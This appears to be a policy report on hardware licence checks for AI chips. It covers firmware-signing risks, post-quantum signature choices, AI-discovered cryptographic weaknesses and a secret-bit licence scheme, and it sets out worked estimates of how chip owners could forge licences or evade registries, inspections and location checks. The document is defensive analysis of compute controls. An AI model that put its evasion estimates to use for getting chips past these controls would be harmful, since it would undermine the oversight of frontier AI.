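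The examples are a little misleading, because Huizenga's text covers only chips designed or marketed for AI data centres. The point about permanence is stronger, since an owner can remove faulty software but not a faulty circuit. However, Nvidia's position leaves out its existing ability to sign firmware for its chips. A government could order it to put a disabling function into a future update, even if today's chips contain none. Owners would be safe only if they refused updates or could inspect them.

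A denial also can't reassure a suspicious buyer, because a company under a secret order would deny it too. The Chinese government had its own reasons to encourage doubt. CSIS argues that the government uses US controls to justify investment in domestic chipmakers. CSIS also draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter jet. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying it, partly because they worry that the United States could control it through its software. If chip buyers switch to other suppliers, the United States loses both sales and its legal authority over the chips they use.

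### What would make such orders harder to carry out?

#### Open designs

Publishing the design and firmware makes it harder to hide a function in them and leaves a state little to gain from demanding the design files. But the state could still order the manufacturer to sign a different, unpublished version of the firmware. To detect that, outsiders need a build process that always produces the same file from the published code, so that they can compare their own build with the file the manufacturer signed.

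The main harm is to the manufacturer's trade secrets. Aarne and Petrie say existing security features are often closely tied to a company's other proprietary systems, so other manufacturers couldn't simply copy them. They suggest that governments and philanthropists could pay for open alternatives.

Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement for the physical enclosure that needs less trust. Each bloc would design the enclosures for the other bloc's chips and would want them to be hard to open. The same arrangement wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that designed it could hide a flaw in the licence mechanism and use that flaw to restrict the other bloc's chips.

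#### A public log of every firmware release

A public log of releases for an AI chip would make it hard to keep an altered release secret. The technique is already common on the web, where browsers such as Chrome expect a website's security certificate to appear in public logs. Apple uses a similar log for the servers that run its cloud AI features, and its devices send data only to servers whose software appears there.

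1. The manufacturer sends the log a fingerprint of each new release, a short number calculated from the whole file.
2. The log adds the fingerprint to a list that can only grow, and returns a signed proof that the release is on it.
3. The chip accepts the release only if it comes with both the manufacturer's signature and this proof.
4. Anyone can watch the list for releases that the manufacturer hasn't explained.

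The proof is small because the log combines fingerprints in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one number represents the whole list. For a list of a million releases, a proof needs about 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A state might order the log's operator to show chips one list and the public another. To prevent this, independent organisations in several countries could sign the current list, and chips could require several of their signatures. A state could also order the manufacturer to describe an altered release as routine maintenance. Fingerprints show that a release exists but not what it does, so watchers would also need the code.

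Running the log would be cheap, but it would only expose an order, not block it, and 10,000 freed chips could reach the EU's threshold in 29 days. Chips could wait to accept a release until it had been in the log for a month, which would give other governments time to react. But every genuine security fix would then arrive a month late, and the chips would need a trustworthy source of the date. Current chips would also need changes to the root of trust, since a chip that accepts anything with Nvidia's signature would accept releases that weren't in the log.

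#### Signers in several countries

Threshold signing allows the key holders to be under different governments, so no state could obtain a signed release by ordering only the holder on its own territory. The holders would have to be independent organisations, because a US order to Nvidia's headquarters could reach its subsidiaries abroad. They would also need to create a new key together, since Nvidia might have kept a copy of any key it once held alone.

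Suppose two rival blocs each appoint three signers. If a release requires three signatures, either bloc can free its own chips without the other. If it requires four, neither bloc can free chips alone, but either can block every release by withholding all three of its signatures. Any threshold high enough to stop one bloc from acting alone gives the other a veto.

If four of the six signers must approve, no single country has a veto, whereas requiring all six would let any one of them block an urgent repair during an unrelated dispute. Allied countries may put pressure on each other, so three signers from the same bloc may offer little more protection than one.

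Each signer would need its own experts to check what it was signing. If six signers each employed ten auditors at $300,000 a year, the total would be $18 million a year, or $18 per chip for a million chips. Governments would probably find the veto harder to accept than the cost.

#### Circuits that no update can change

If the licence check and its public key are built into the chip's wiring, as in Petrie's main design, the manufacturer cannot remove them by signing an update. This is the strongest protection against an order made after the chips are manufactured. A state would have to act before manufacture or order the authoriser to issue licences. The design therefore works best when signers in several countries share control of the authoriser's key.

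The drawback is that nobody can repair a mistake in chips already sold. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at more than $500 million, and says that major changes typically take two to three years to validate. A corrected circuit might need only part of that work, but it would help only new chips. Manufacturers could reduce the risk by making only the signature check and the counter permanent, and leaving everything else open to updates.

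## What happens when the cryptography ages?

A signature check that nobody can update has to stay secure for as long as the chip is in use. In Petrie's main design, neither the public key nor the checking circuit can be updated, because both are part of the chip's wiring.

Petrie fixed the key in the wiring so that nobody could set the wrong one, and this also protects the check from government orders. An update route would weaken both protections. It would also need a way to recognise genuine updates, normally another signature. If that signature used the same broken method, an attacker could forge updates too.

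### One calculation for every chip

Anyone who can forge licences for one public key can forge them for every chip that contains that key. This is a class break, and the attacker doesn't have to open a chip or enter the authoriser's building.

An attacker who can calculate a private key from its public key also bypasses most of the defences against key theft. A security module only stops thieves from copying the private key. Threshold signing doesn't help either, because the separate holders produce signatures for a single public key, and the attacker can calculate the matching private key without any of their shares. Giving each batch of chips its own key helps only if each calculation is slow. If one took 12 minutes, an attacker could work through 100 keys in 20 hours.

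### What a quantum computer would do

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the signer creates a public key by combining a fixed starting point on a curve with itself a secret number of times. That secret number is the private key. For a 256-bit curve, computing the public key from the private key takes a few hundred steps, but the best published method of recovering the private key from the public key on an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. RSA, an older signature method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors.

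Both problems contain a hidden repeating pattern, and in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find it efficiently. Such a machine works with qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers have to combine hundreds of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, collected these estimates of what an attack would take:

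| Target | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA-2048, older estimate | About 6,190 | About 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048, 2025 estimate | 1,399 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| RSA-3072, 2025 estimate | 2,043 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| 256-bit elliptic curve, March 2026 estimate | 1,200 to 1,450 | Under 500,000 | Minutes |

Elliptic curves need smaller keys than RSA, which is why Petrie can fit a checking circuit into each block, but they are also easier for a quantum computer to break. Estimates of the number of qubits needed have fallen quickly. In October 2025, *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (2025) estimated that breaking P-256, the most common 256-bit curve, would take about 4,300 logical qubits. Five months later, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*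 (2026) gave 1,200 for a similar curve. Better algorithms explain only part of the drop, because the October figure assumes a flat grid of qubits in which distant ones can't interact directly.

Whether an attack is practical also depends on how many operations it needs. An earlier design needed only about 1,100 logical qubits, but so many operations that it would have taken far too long to run. The March design needs 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations with 1,200 qubits, or 70 million with 1,450. At 10 microseconds each, 70 million operations take about 12 minutes.

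The March team kept its circuits secret and published a cryptographic proof that they work as described. The secrecy delayed others very little. Żarski and colleagues report that an independent group published a design with similar resource requirements in June. By late July, entrants in an open contest, some of them using AI, had more than halved the combined score for qubits and operations in the most resource-intensive step.

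Today's machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits, which is at least 100 times too few, and the qubits aren't yet reliable enough. As an illustration, if the largest machine had 3,000 qubits and that number doubled every year, it would reach the required 500,000 in early 2034. If better algorithms also halved the requirement every two years, machines would be large enough in late 2031. Nobody knows either rate, and changing the doubling time by a few months shifts the date by years.

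### The weaknesses that AI found in 2026

Elliptic curves may not last until then. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies traced the weaknesses to the underlying mathematics and ruled out an immediate threat to the public. They won't publish their methods. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid.

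Neither the companies nor the agencies named the algorithm, so cryptographers tried to infer it from the NSA's advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA had told operators to find and remove several methods, including some of these curves, but suggested that the larger P-384 curve and RSA with at least 3,072 bits might be usable for a while. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA-3072, so the same list could have appeared without any new attack.

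Later evidence favours Valsorda. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys from the organisations that certify websites. Worry about quantum computers doesn't explain why Google would single out P-256, since a somewhat larger machine would break P-384 too. Then, on 8 December, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the weakness is in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be exploited without a quantum computer.

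So AI has very probably weakened a widely used signature method. The extent of the weakening isn't public, but it matters a great deal for chips. An attack that cut the work from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>100</sup> would still be out of reach, but a state might be able to afford one that cut it to 2<sup>70</sup>.

Petrie doesn't specify a curve for the security blocks. If designers switched from a 256-bit curve to a 384-bit one such as P-384, and the circuit grew in proportion, it would need about 54,000 transistors instead of 36,000. Even then, 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 0.7% of an H100-sized chip. But Valsorda considers P-384 only a stopgap. In existing attestation systems, Intel's CPUs sign their reports with P-256, while AMD's CPUs and Nvidia's H100 use P-384, so Intel's reports may be the first to become unreliable.

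### Official dates for retiring these methods

Well before December, governments had planned the move to "post-quantum" methods, which should resist quantum computers. The first major deadline in CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for classified and military systems, is 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives the dates from a US executive order of June 2026, and *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026) mentions a shared US and British goal.

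| Date | Requirement or goal |
| --- | --- |
| 1 January 2027 | New equipment for US national security systems must support CNSA 2.0, with some exceptions |
| After 2030 | NIST's draft plan discourages the weaker versions of RSA and elliptic-curve signatures |
| Start of 2031 | US and British goal for quantum-resistant encryption |
| 2031 | The most important US government systems must use post-quantum signatures |
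| 2035 | US agencies must finish the whole move |
| After 2035 | NIST's draft plan forbids all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures |

NIST's November 2024 draft counts P-256 among the stronger versions, which would stay acceptable until 2035. A designer who followed the draft could reasonably have chosen P-256 for a chip due to retire in 2034. That choice looks much riskier after December's announcements.

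None of these dates applies directly to a licence check in an AI chip, but the NSA's warning to equipment buyers fits it well. The agency said that leaving out quantum-resistant protection at purchase could "require costly hardware replacement".

### An illustrative timeline

The years below are assumptions, not forecasts.

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2026 | Designers choose an elliptic-curve method and fix it in the circuits |
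| 2028 | The first chips go on sale |
| 2032 | Someone becomes able to forge licences |
| 2034 | The first chips leave service after six years |

The restriction works on the first chips for four of their six years. It works for only one year on a chip sold at the start of 2031. If the manufacturer sells a million chips a year from 2028 to 2031, all with the same key, the attacker can unlock all four million as soon as the first forgery succeeds.

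The chips from 2028 may no longer matter for frontier AI by 2032, on Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how fast new generations displace old ones. Those from 2031 would still be important. To have no vulnerable chips in service in 2032, the manufacturer would have to stop selling them in 2026, two years before the first one goes on sale. On these assumptions, it makes no sense to build a chip that relies on elliptic curves alone. If December's weakness led to a practical attack by 2028, the restriction would never work.

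A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once a machine exists that can break the encryption, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. Signatures don't have this weakness, because a licence forged in 2032 can't make a chip run in 2029. Many organisations therefore planned to replace their encryption first and their signatures later, but Valsorda now thinks signatures have become urgent too.

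Chip designers have to choose a cryptographic method years before the chip goes on sale. If that method is later broken, signed records also lose some of their value. Suppose a guarantee processor certified in 2029 that a training run had stayed below a treaty limit, and its signature method was broken by 2033. An inspector who first saw the certificate then couldn't tell whether someone had forged it the week before. Parties could avoid this by exchanging certificates, or fingerprints of them, as soon as the processor issues them.

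### Possible replacements

Three kinds of replacement are mature enough to consider. Lattice-based signatures rely on the difficulty of finding short combinations in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. NIST standardised one, ML-DSA, in August 2024. Hash-based signatures rely only on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. They include SLH-DSA, standardised at the same time, and the older LMS and XMSS. The third option is AES, the shared-key cipher used in some of Petrie's additional blocks.

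The circuit sizes for the replacements below are rough estimates, because Petrie gives no figures for post-quantum signatures and the paper's AES figure is too small.

| Method | Size of one licence signature | Transistors per block | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | 64 bytes | About 36,000 | Quantum computers, and probably the 2026 weakness |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 2,420 bytes | Several hundred thousand | Younger mathematics, large circuit |
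| SLH-DSA, a compact version | 7,856 bytes | 50,000 to 100,000 | Long signatures, slow signing |
| LMS or XMSS | About 2,500 bytes | 50,000 to 100,000 | Forgery if the signer repeats a one-time key |
| AES-256 | 16 bytes | About 40,000 | The authoriser must hold every chip's secrets |

#### Lattices

ML-DSA, the natural choice for software, is a poor fit for thousands of tiny blocks. It works with lists of 256 numbers of 23 bits each. Storing one list takes 5,888 bits, or about 35,000 transistors in the most compact ordinary memory, which is nearly as many as Petrie allows for a whole block. Checking a signature requires several lists, plus circuits for arithmetic and hashing. If a complete block took 400,000 transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of a chip with 80 billion transistors. A thousand would take up only 0.5%, so designers could still include some.

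In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had passed two rounds of NIST's evaluation. The attack recovered the key for a small test version in under four hours on one 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July. The attack doesn't work on ML-DSA, and no product relied on HAWK.

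Around the start of December, Anthropic published a second result, a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice that ML-DSA uses. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) explains that ML-DSA remains secure against it. Valsorda finds the result mildly encouraging, because it suggests that the AI companies have examined ML-DSA and found nothing worse, but Anthropic said that its findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". That is little reason to avoid ML-DSA in software, which can change again, but a better reason not to make it the only check in a circuit that has to last until 2034.

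#### Hash functions

Hash-based signatures are the most conservative option, because a forger would have to break the hash function. A quantum computer helps much less with that than with breaking elliptic-curve signatures. The circuit can also be small, since a compact version of SHA-256, a standard hash function, takes about 10,000 gates, and the block can reuse it for the few thousand hashes that a check requires.

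The extra work falls on the authoriser and the network. In the earlier example of a data centre with 100,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip, each round of licences came to 64 gigabytes. With SLH-DSA it would be 7.9 terabytes, which still fits on a single large hard drive. Signing is harder, because each SLH-DSA signature of this kind takes about two million hashes. Signing 116,000 licences a second would therefore require more than 200 billion hashes a second, the work of thousands of processor cores.

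The authoriser could avoid most of this by signing one combined fingerprint for all the nonces from a chip. Each block would check the signature and then a short proof that its nonce was included, like the proofs in a public log of firmware releases. A million chips with daily licences would then need about 12 signatures a second, and the 7.9 terabytes would shrink to roughly 450 gigabytes.

LMS and XMSS are faster and have shorter signatures, and the NSA already approves them for signing firmware. But each signature uses up a one-time key, and if the authoriser uses the same key for two different messages, an attacker may be able to forge licences. This makes backups dangerous, because a restored backup may not record which one-time keys the authoriser has already used. An organisation that keeps several copies of its key to guard against loss, as Petrie recommends, would have to give each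 copy a separate set of one-time keys.

#### Shared secret keys

AES has the strongest record of the three. The best known quantum attack on AES-256 needs about 2<sup>128</sup> steps in sequence, and adding more machines helps little. In July, Claude also sped up an attack on a shortened AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack is still impractical. The shortened version has seven rounds of scrambling, while the full AES-128 has ten and AES-256 has fourteen.

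The weakness is still the authoriser's collection of keys. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authoriser would hold 10 billion keys, or 320 gigabytes. It could instead calculate every key from one short master key, but then anyone who stole that key could again unlock every chip. Rival states would also find it harder to share control, since anyone who can check an AES licence can also create one.

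#### Combining methods

The protection from Petrie's mix of block designs depends on where the blocks are. If half the computing units have elliptic-curve blocks and the other half have hash-based ones, an attacker who breaks elliptic curves can use half the chip. Making every route for data pass through both kinds would prevent that attacker from using any of it, but would also raise the risk of lockout, because losing either licence key would stop the chip.

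It is safer to require both methods from the first day than to include the second in reserve and switch it on later by burning a fuse. The owner of a smuggled chip would never burn the fuse, and once licences can be forged, the authoriser can no longer compel the owner to do so by withholding them.

Some roots of trust can already check post-quantum signatures. Caliptra, the open design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started, can check LMS signatures on firmware as well as elliptic-curve ones, and version 2.0 added ML-DSA. OpenTitan can check SLH-DSA signatures when a device starts. Rambus sells a commercial root of trust that supports ML-DSA, LMS and XMSS. Each of these designs puts one checking circuit on a chip, where even a million extra transistors hardly matter. A firmware licence or a guarantee processor could therefore adopt post-quantum signatures with little new engineering.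 Putting a checking circuit in each of thousands of small blocks would require a new, much more compact design.

### A block without cryptography

Petrie's most unusual proposal relies on no mathematical assumptions. Before the chip leaves a trusted facility, the manufacturer stores 10,000 random secret bits in each block and gives the authoriser a copy. To request a licence, the block picks 50 positions at random, and a valid licence contains the 50 bits stored there. Because the bits are random, advances in mathematics or quantum computing don't help an attacker predict them.

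However, every licence reveals some of the secret. Petrie assumes one licence a month plus some extra ones after restarts, or about 100 in five years. These would reveal at most 5,000 bits, half of the secret. A chip owner who had kept every old licence would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and would have to guess the other 25, which would take about 34 million (2<sup>25</sup>) guesses. If the block takes a second to check each guess, the attack would take about a year.

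The estimate has two errors, which work in opposite directions. One is that it treats every request as average. Requests vary, and an attacker benefits far more from an easy one than they lose on a hard one. With 20 unknown bits, a guess is 32 times as likely to succeed as with 25. If half the secret is known and the block issues a new request after every wrong guess, the chance of success per attempt is:

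(1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2)<sup>50</sup> = (3/4)<sup>50</sup> ≈ 1 in 1.8 million

That is about 2<sup>21</sup> attempts, not 2<sup>25</sup>. Petrie adds a one-second delay to every new request and every check, so the attack would take about 41 days.

The other error makes the block look weaker than it is. Because the positions are random, later licences often repeat bits that earlier ones revealed. After 100 licences, the known share is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 39%, not 50%. With that correction, the same attack takes 68 million attempts and more than four years.

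| Share of the secret known | How the block handles guesses | Average time to forge one licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (Petrie's estimate) | Many guesses at one average request | About 1 year |
| 50% | New request after each wrong guess | 41 days |
| 39%, after 100 licences | New request after each wrong guess | 4.3 years |
| 39%, after 100 licences | Owner can skip requests and guess repeatedly | 14 hours |
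| 63%, after 200 licences | New request after each wrong guess | 14 hours |

Petrie's figure of a year is therefore about right for some versions of the design and badly wrong for others. The difference is whether an owner can skip a hard request and then make many guesses at an easy one, which the paper leaves open. Restarting the chip might be enough to get a new request. Even if each restart took a minute, forging a licence would take only about three days.

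The number of licences matters just as much. Doubling it from 100 to 200 cuts the time from over four years to 14 hours, so an owner could claim frequent power cuts to get more licences and deliberately weaken the secret. The authoriser would have to count the licences for each block and refuse to exceed a fixed number, even for honest owners with unreliable electricity.

Each forged licence gives one block one more month's allowance. If forging a licence took more than four years, the chip would be idle about 98% of the time. If it took 14 hours, the chip could run almost continuously, because the owner can attack all its blocks at the same time.

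A larger secret would reduce this risk and need fairly little extra storage. With 20,000 secret bits instead of 10,000, 100 licences would reveal only 22% of the secret. Forging a licence would then take about 55 days if the owner could skip requests, and more than 3,000 years if the block issued a new request after each wrong guess and prevented skipping. The larger secret would take up more space in every block, and the authoriser would have more data to store. For a million chips with 1,000 of these blocks each, the authoriser would have to store 2.5 terabytes and keep all of it secret for as long as the chips are in use.

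## Could a breach be noticed and contained, and is an imperfect restriction worth having?

A chip that stays in service for six years may outlast some of its defences. Designers and regulators could make sure that attacks leave traces, take time and unlock only a limited number of chips, instead of trying to make the chips unbreakable. Others could then respond to an attack before the attacker had gained much.

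Defenders might not have long to notice a breach. On the figures used earlier, 10,000 unlocked H100s need 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and 100,000 need about three. Investigators can still identify the culprit later, but by then the trained model exists and its owner can copy it.

### Watching from outside the chip

| Measure | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
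| --- | --- | --- |
| Registry | Chips missing from their declared owner | Unregistered chips, and anything done to a chip that stays in place |
| Random inspection | Replicas, missing chips, interposers, broken seals | Stolen keys, hidden changes to circuits, secret sites |
| Tamper-evident seal | A device that someone has opened | Firmware flaws, forged licences, changes made before sealing |
| Location check | Chips that have moved or gone silent | Tampering on site, remote users, chips whose keys someone has copied |
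| Power and network monitoring | Large clusters that run without licences, however the owner unlocked them | Small clusters, and training disguised as other work |

#### Registries

A registry records who owns each chip and where it should be. Aarne and Petrie would also register unrestricted AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, so that inspectors could recognise an undeclared cluster or production line. They expect high coverage to be fairly easy to achieve, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of these chips and already have to keep export records.

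But the registered buyer may be a front company. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used trade and company records to trace the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under US scrutiny. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this record-keeping to be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use the records.

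#### Inspections and seals

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If the owner of 100,000 chips has secretly sold 10,000 of them, checking 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1,000 are gone, inspectors need to check 299 for the same chance.

Reading serial numbers isn't enough, since the defendants in a smuggling case brought in March 2026 allegedly put real stickers on dummy servers. An inspector could disconnect the server from the network and then have each sampled chip sign a random number. Disconnecting the server prevents a replica from forwarding the request to the real chip elsewhere. The test works only if nobody has extracted the chip's key.

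Owners can also prepare for a visit they expect. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose periodic audits from several options, but Rehman objects that a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman proposes making visits at random or with very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do alongside their scheduled visits.

A tagging scheme from nuclear arms control would make it harder to move equipment before an inspection. The owner receives one tag for each permitted item, and each tag contains a motion sensor. At a surprise inspection, the owner must produce a tag for every item on the site, and any item without one is a violation. The sensors show whether anyone has brought tags in during the past day or two. For AI chips, one tag per rack would probably be more practical than one per chip. The tags would reveal extra chips at a declared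 site, but would not reveal a secret site.

Surprise visits would have to be frequent to catch a forbidden training run in progress. If inspectors arrive at random times, once a year on average, they have about an 8% chance of arriving during a 29-day run. Monthly visits raise this to 61% and weekly visits to 98%.

Few agencies could afford such inspections at many sites. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers inspections effective but costly and would reserve them for high-risk exports. The US government has requested $450 million for its entire export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, in fiscal year 2027. Private auditors could help, but the agency has no system for accrediting them. Video tours are cheaper, but an owner could stage one or generate the footage with AI.

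Seals make infrequent visits more useful, because a broken seal stays broken until the next inspection. Aarne and Petrie would add tamper-resistant cameras and a log in each device that records when it was switched off. An attacker may have to power a chip down to work on it, so the owner would have to explain every shutdown. Someone who took full control of the device might rewrite its log, but that wouldn't alter the camera footage.

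#### Location checks

CSET assessed physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. It asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and checks by signal delay met all four criteria. Satellite positioning is a poor choice because attackers can fake the signals, which often can't get through a data centre's walls anyway, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

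The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of the two methods. Feldgoise told Tavenner that there was no scenario in which physical inspections found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. The comparison covers only diverted chips, though, and signal-delay checks can't detect a broken seal. CSET recommends using signal-delay checks as the main method and inspections to follow up on leads.

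CSET concludes that such a system would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings limit its net value. CSET would let companies choose their own methods during a test period before the government imposed any. One organisation would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party would run the servers.

CSET expects a "non-trivial" cost, which is hard to compare with the estimate of under $1 million that Ansari cites. That estimate comes from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* and covers a software-only system for several years. Following up the leads could easily cost more than the servers. For example, 500 visits a year at $20,000 each would cost $10 million.

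The checks are also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that they are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. A signal in optical fibre can travel about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so an unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond can cause an error of that size. The checks can therefore distinguish a chip in Kuala Lumpur from one in Beijing, but not a chip in an approved data centre from one in a laboratory across town.

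If an owner delays a chip's replies, the location check can only place the chip within a larger area. Frequent delays would look suspicious, but a poor connection can also cause them. Avellar adds that the checks reveal little during shipping and storage, when resellers have a good opportunity to divert chips. A regulator could treat missing replies as a warning, but if 2% of a million exported chips were in storage or under repair, 20,000 chips that had not been diverted would also fail to reply.

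A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. Martin reports that new US rules address remote access in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that Nvidia plans to apply them worldwide.

Nvidia has decided to require some foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, which will be a useful test of location checks. The company hasn't given a start date or said what will happen to operators that refuse. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports behind the tool work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100.

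#### Power and network monitoring

Electricity use can reveal a breach whatever method the attacker used, because unlocked chips still need power. If each H100 accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10,000 of them draw 14 megawatts. That is more than 90 times the average power Ansari gives for training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022. Infrared images can also reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre.

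Monitoring electricity use works best where the authoriser knows how many chips should be running. If a site has licences for 50,000 chips and secretly runs 10,000 more, it uses about 20% more electricity than it should. An extra 1,000 chips would add only 2%, which the owner could blame on hot weather.

Without such a baseline, power data can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari cites software that also looks at network traffic and processor activity and recognises AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 data centres were hiding a training run and the software judged each centre correctly 95% of the time, it would flag about 10 centres that were hiding one and 50 that weren't.

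Developers who want to hide can also reduce the traffic between their machines. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on widely separated computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way. These models are small by frontier standards, but network monitoring will become less useful if the method works for larger ones.

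### What can be done after a breach?

The authoriser can revoke keys, refuse new licences or have the hardware replaced. Which of these works depends on what the attacker has broken.

| Breach | Quickest response | What stays out of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chip's attestation key extracted | Reject that key | The chip's computing, if it needs no licence |
| Flaw in a firmware licence | Issue an update and refuse licences to older versions | Chips that no longer need licences |
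| Stolen key for a firmware licence | Issue an update with a new public key | Chips whose owners refuse the update |
| Stolen or forgeable key for security blocks | Replace the chips | Every chip that accepts the key |
| Hardware Trojan | Stop using the affected batch and replace it | Chips whose owners keep them |

Refusing licences affects only chips that still need them. If someone unlocked 10,000 chips out of a million, refusing licences to the other 990,000 would punish honest owners and leave the attacker's chips running. Refusal is more useful when a location check shows that chips have moved but nobody has unlocked them yet.

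A government can also deny the attacker spare parts and repairs, though this works slowly. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the attacker couldn't replace them, about 8,100 of the 10,000 would still work after four years.

#### How long replacement takes

Only new hardware can completely fix a flaw in a chip's circuits or a compromised key built into its wiring. Petrie and Aarne estimate that introducing a guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Ansari cites 5.5 to 8 years, made up of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so their similarity is weak confirmation.

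Repairing an existing design could be faster than developing a new one. If a manufacturer found a serious flaw in December 2026 and needed the two to three years that CSIS gives for validating major changes, corrected chips would go on sale between December 2028 and December 2029. If replacing the old chips then took the 2.7 to 3.9 years that Petrie and Aarne estimate, the faulty chips would stop mattering for frontier AI between mid-2031 and late 2033. The manufacturer would also have to stop selling the faulty design in the meantime, or the number of vulnerable chips would keep growing.

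Old chips lose importance mainly because the world keeps adding new ones. If total AI computing power doubled every year, the chips in use today would make up about 6% of it after four years. If it grew by 50% a year, they would still make up 20%.

### Layers that fail together

Several imperfect checks can protect well together, as long as they fail for different reasons. Suppose three checks each miss a breach 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same breach only 0.8% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance that a single cause disables them all, the chance of missing the breach rises to 5.8%. Adding three more checks with the same weakness would reduce it only to 5.0%.

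The chip's private key is one such common cause. A location check, a usage report and an inspector's request for a signature may all depend on it, so extracting it could defeat all three for that chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

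The manufacturer also has a conflict of interest. Nvidia puts the keys in its chips, signs their firmware, publishes the reference values for attestation and supplies the location software. CSET recommends having a third party run the location servers, which would reduce the conflict, but the servers would still rely on keys that Nvidia had installed.

A single government may control even more layers. The United States could give orders to the manufacturer, act as the authoriser and employ the inspectors. This matters little when the United States is trying to catch smugglers, because it wants every layer to work. But under a treaty that also bound the United States, a rival would have good reason to count all three as one layer.

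Aarne and Petrie describe their controls on production as "largely independent layers". An attacker would have to corrupt factory equipment, the random distribution of chips and a testing site, and then hope that further testing missed the change. The layers are no longer independent if one state runs the factory and the testing sites and chooses the samples.

Intelligence agencies could also detect violations without relying on the chips. Aarne and Petrie expect them to look for unexplained buildings in satellite images, investigate possible front companies and notice when a rival's AI researchers suddenly change their behaviour. But an agency may not want to reveal how it learned of a violation, so its evidence could be hard to use in public.

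### How secure is secure enough?

Authors disagree about how secure a restriction must be to be worth having, partly because they have different opponents in mind. A device that deters a smuggler may be useless against a state that has already decided to leave a treaty.

#### Withstanding a state

IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a three-year research programme, costing about $30 million, to build an openly designed prototype of a guarantee processor. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that wipes its secrets and disables the chip if someone breaks in.

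There are good reasons to aim this high. Tamper evidence won't deter a state that no longer fears discovery, and rival states may refuse to limit their own AI unless they are confident that the restrictions on the other side's chips will hold.

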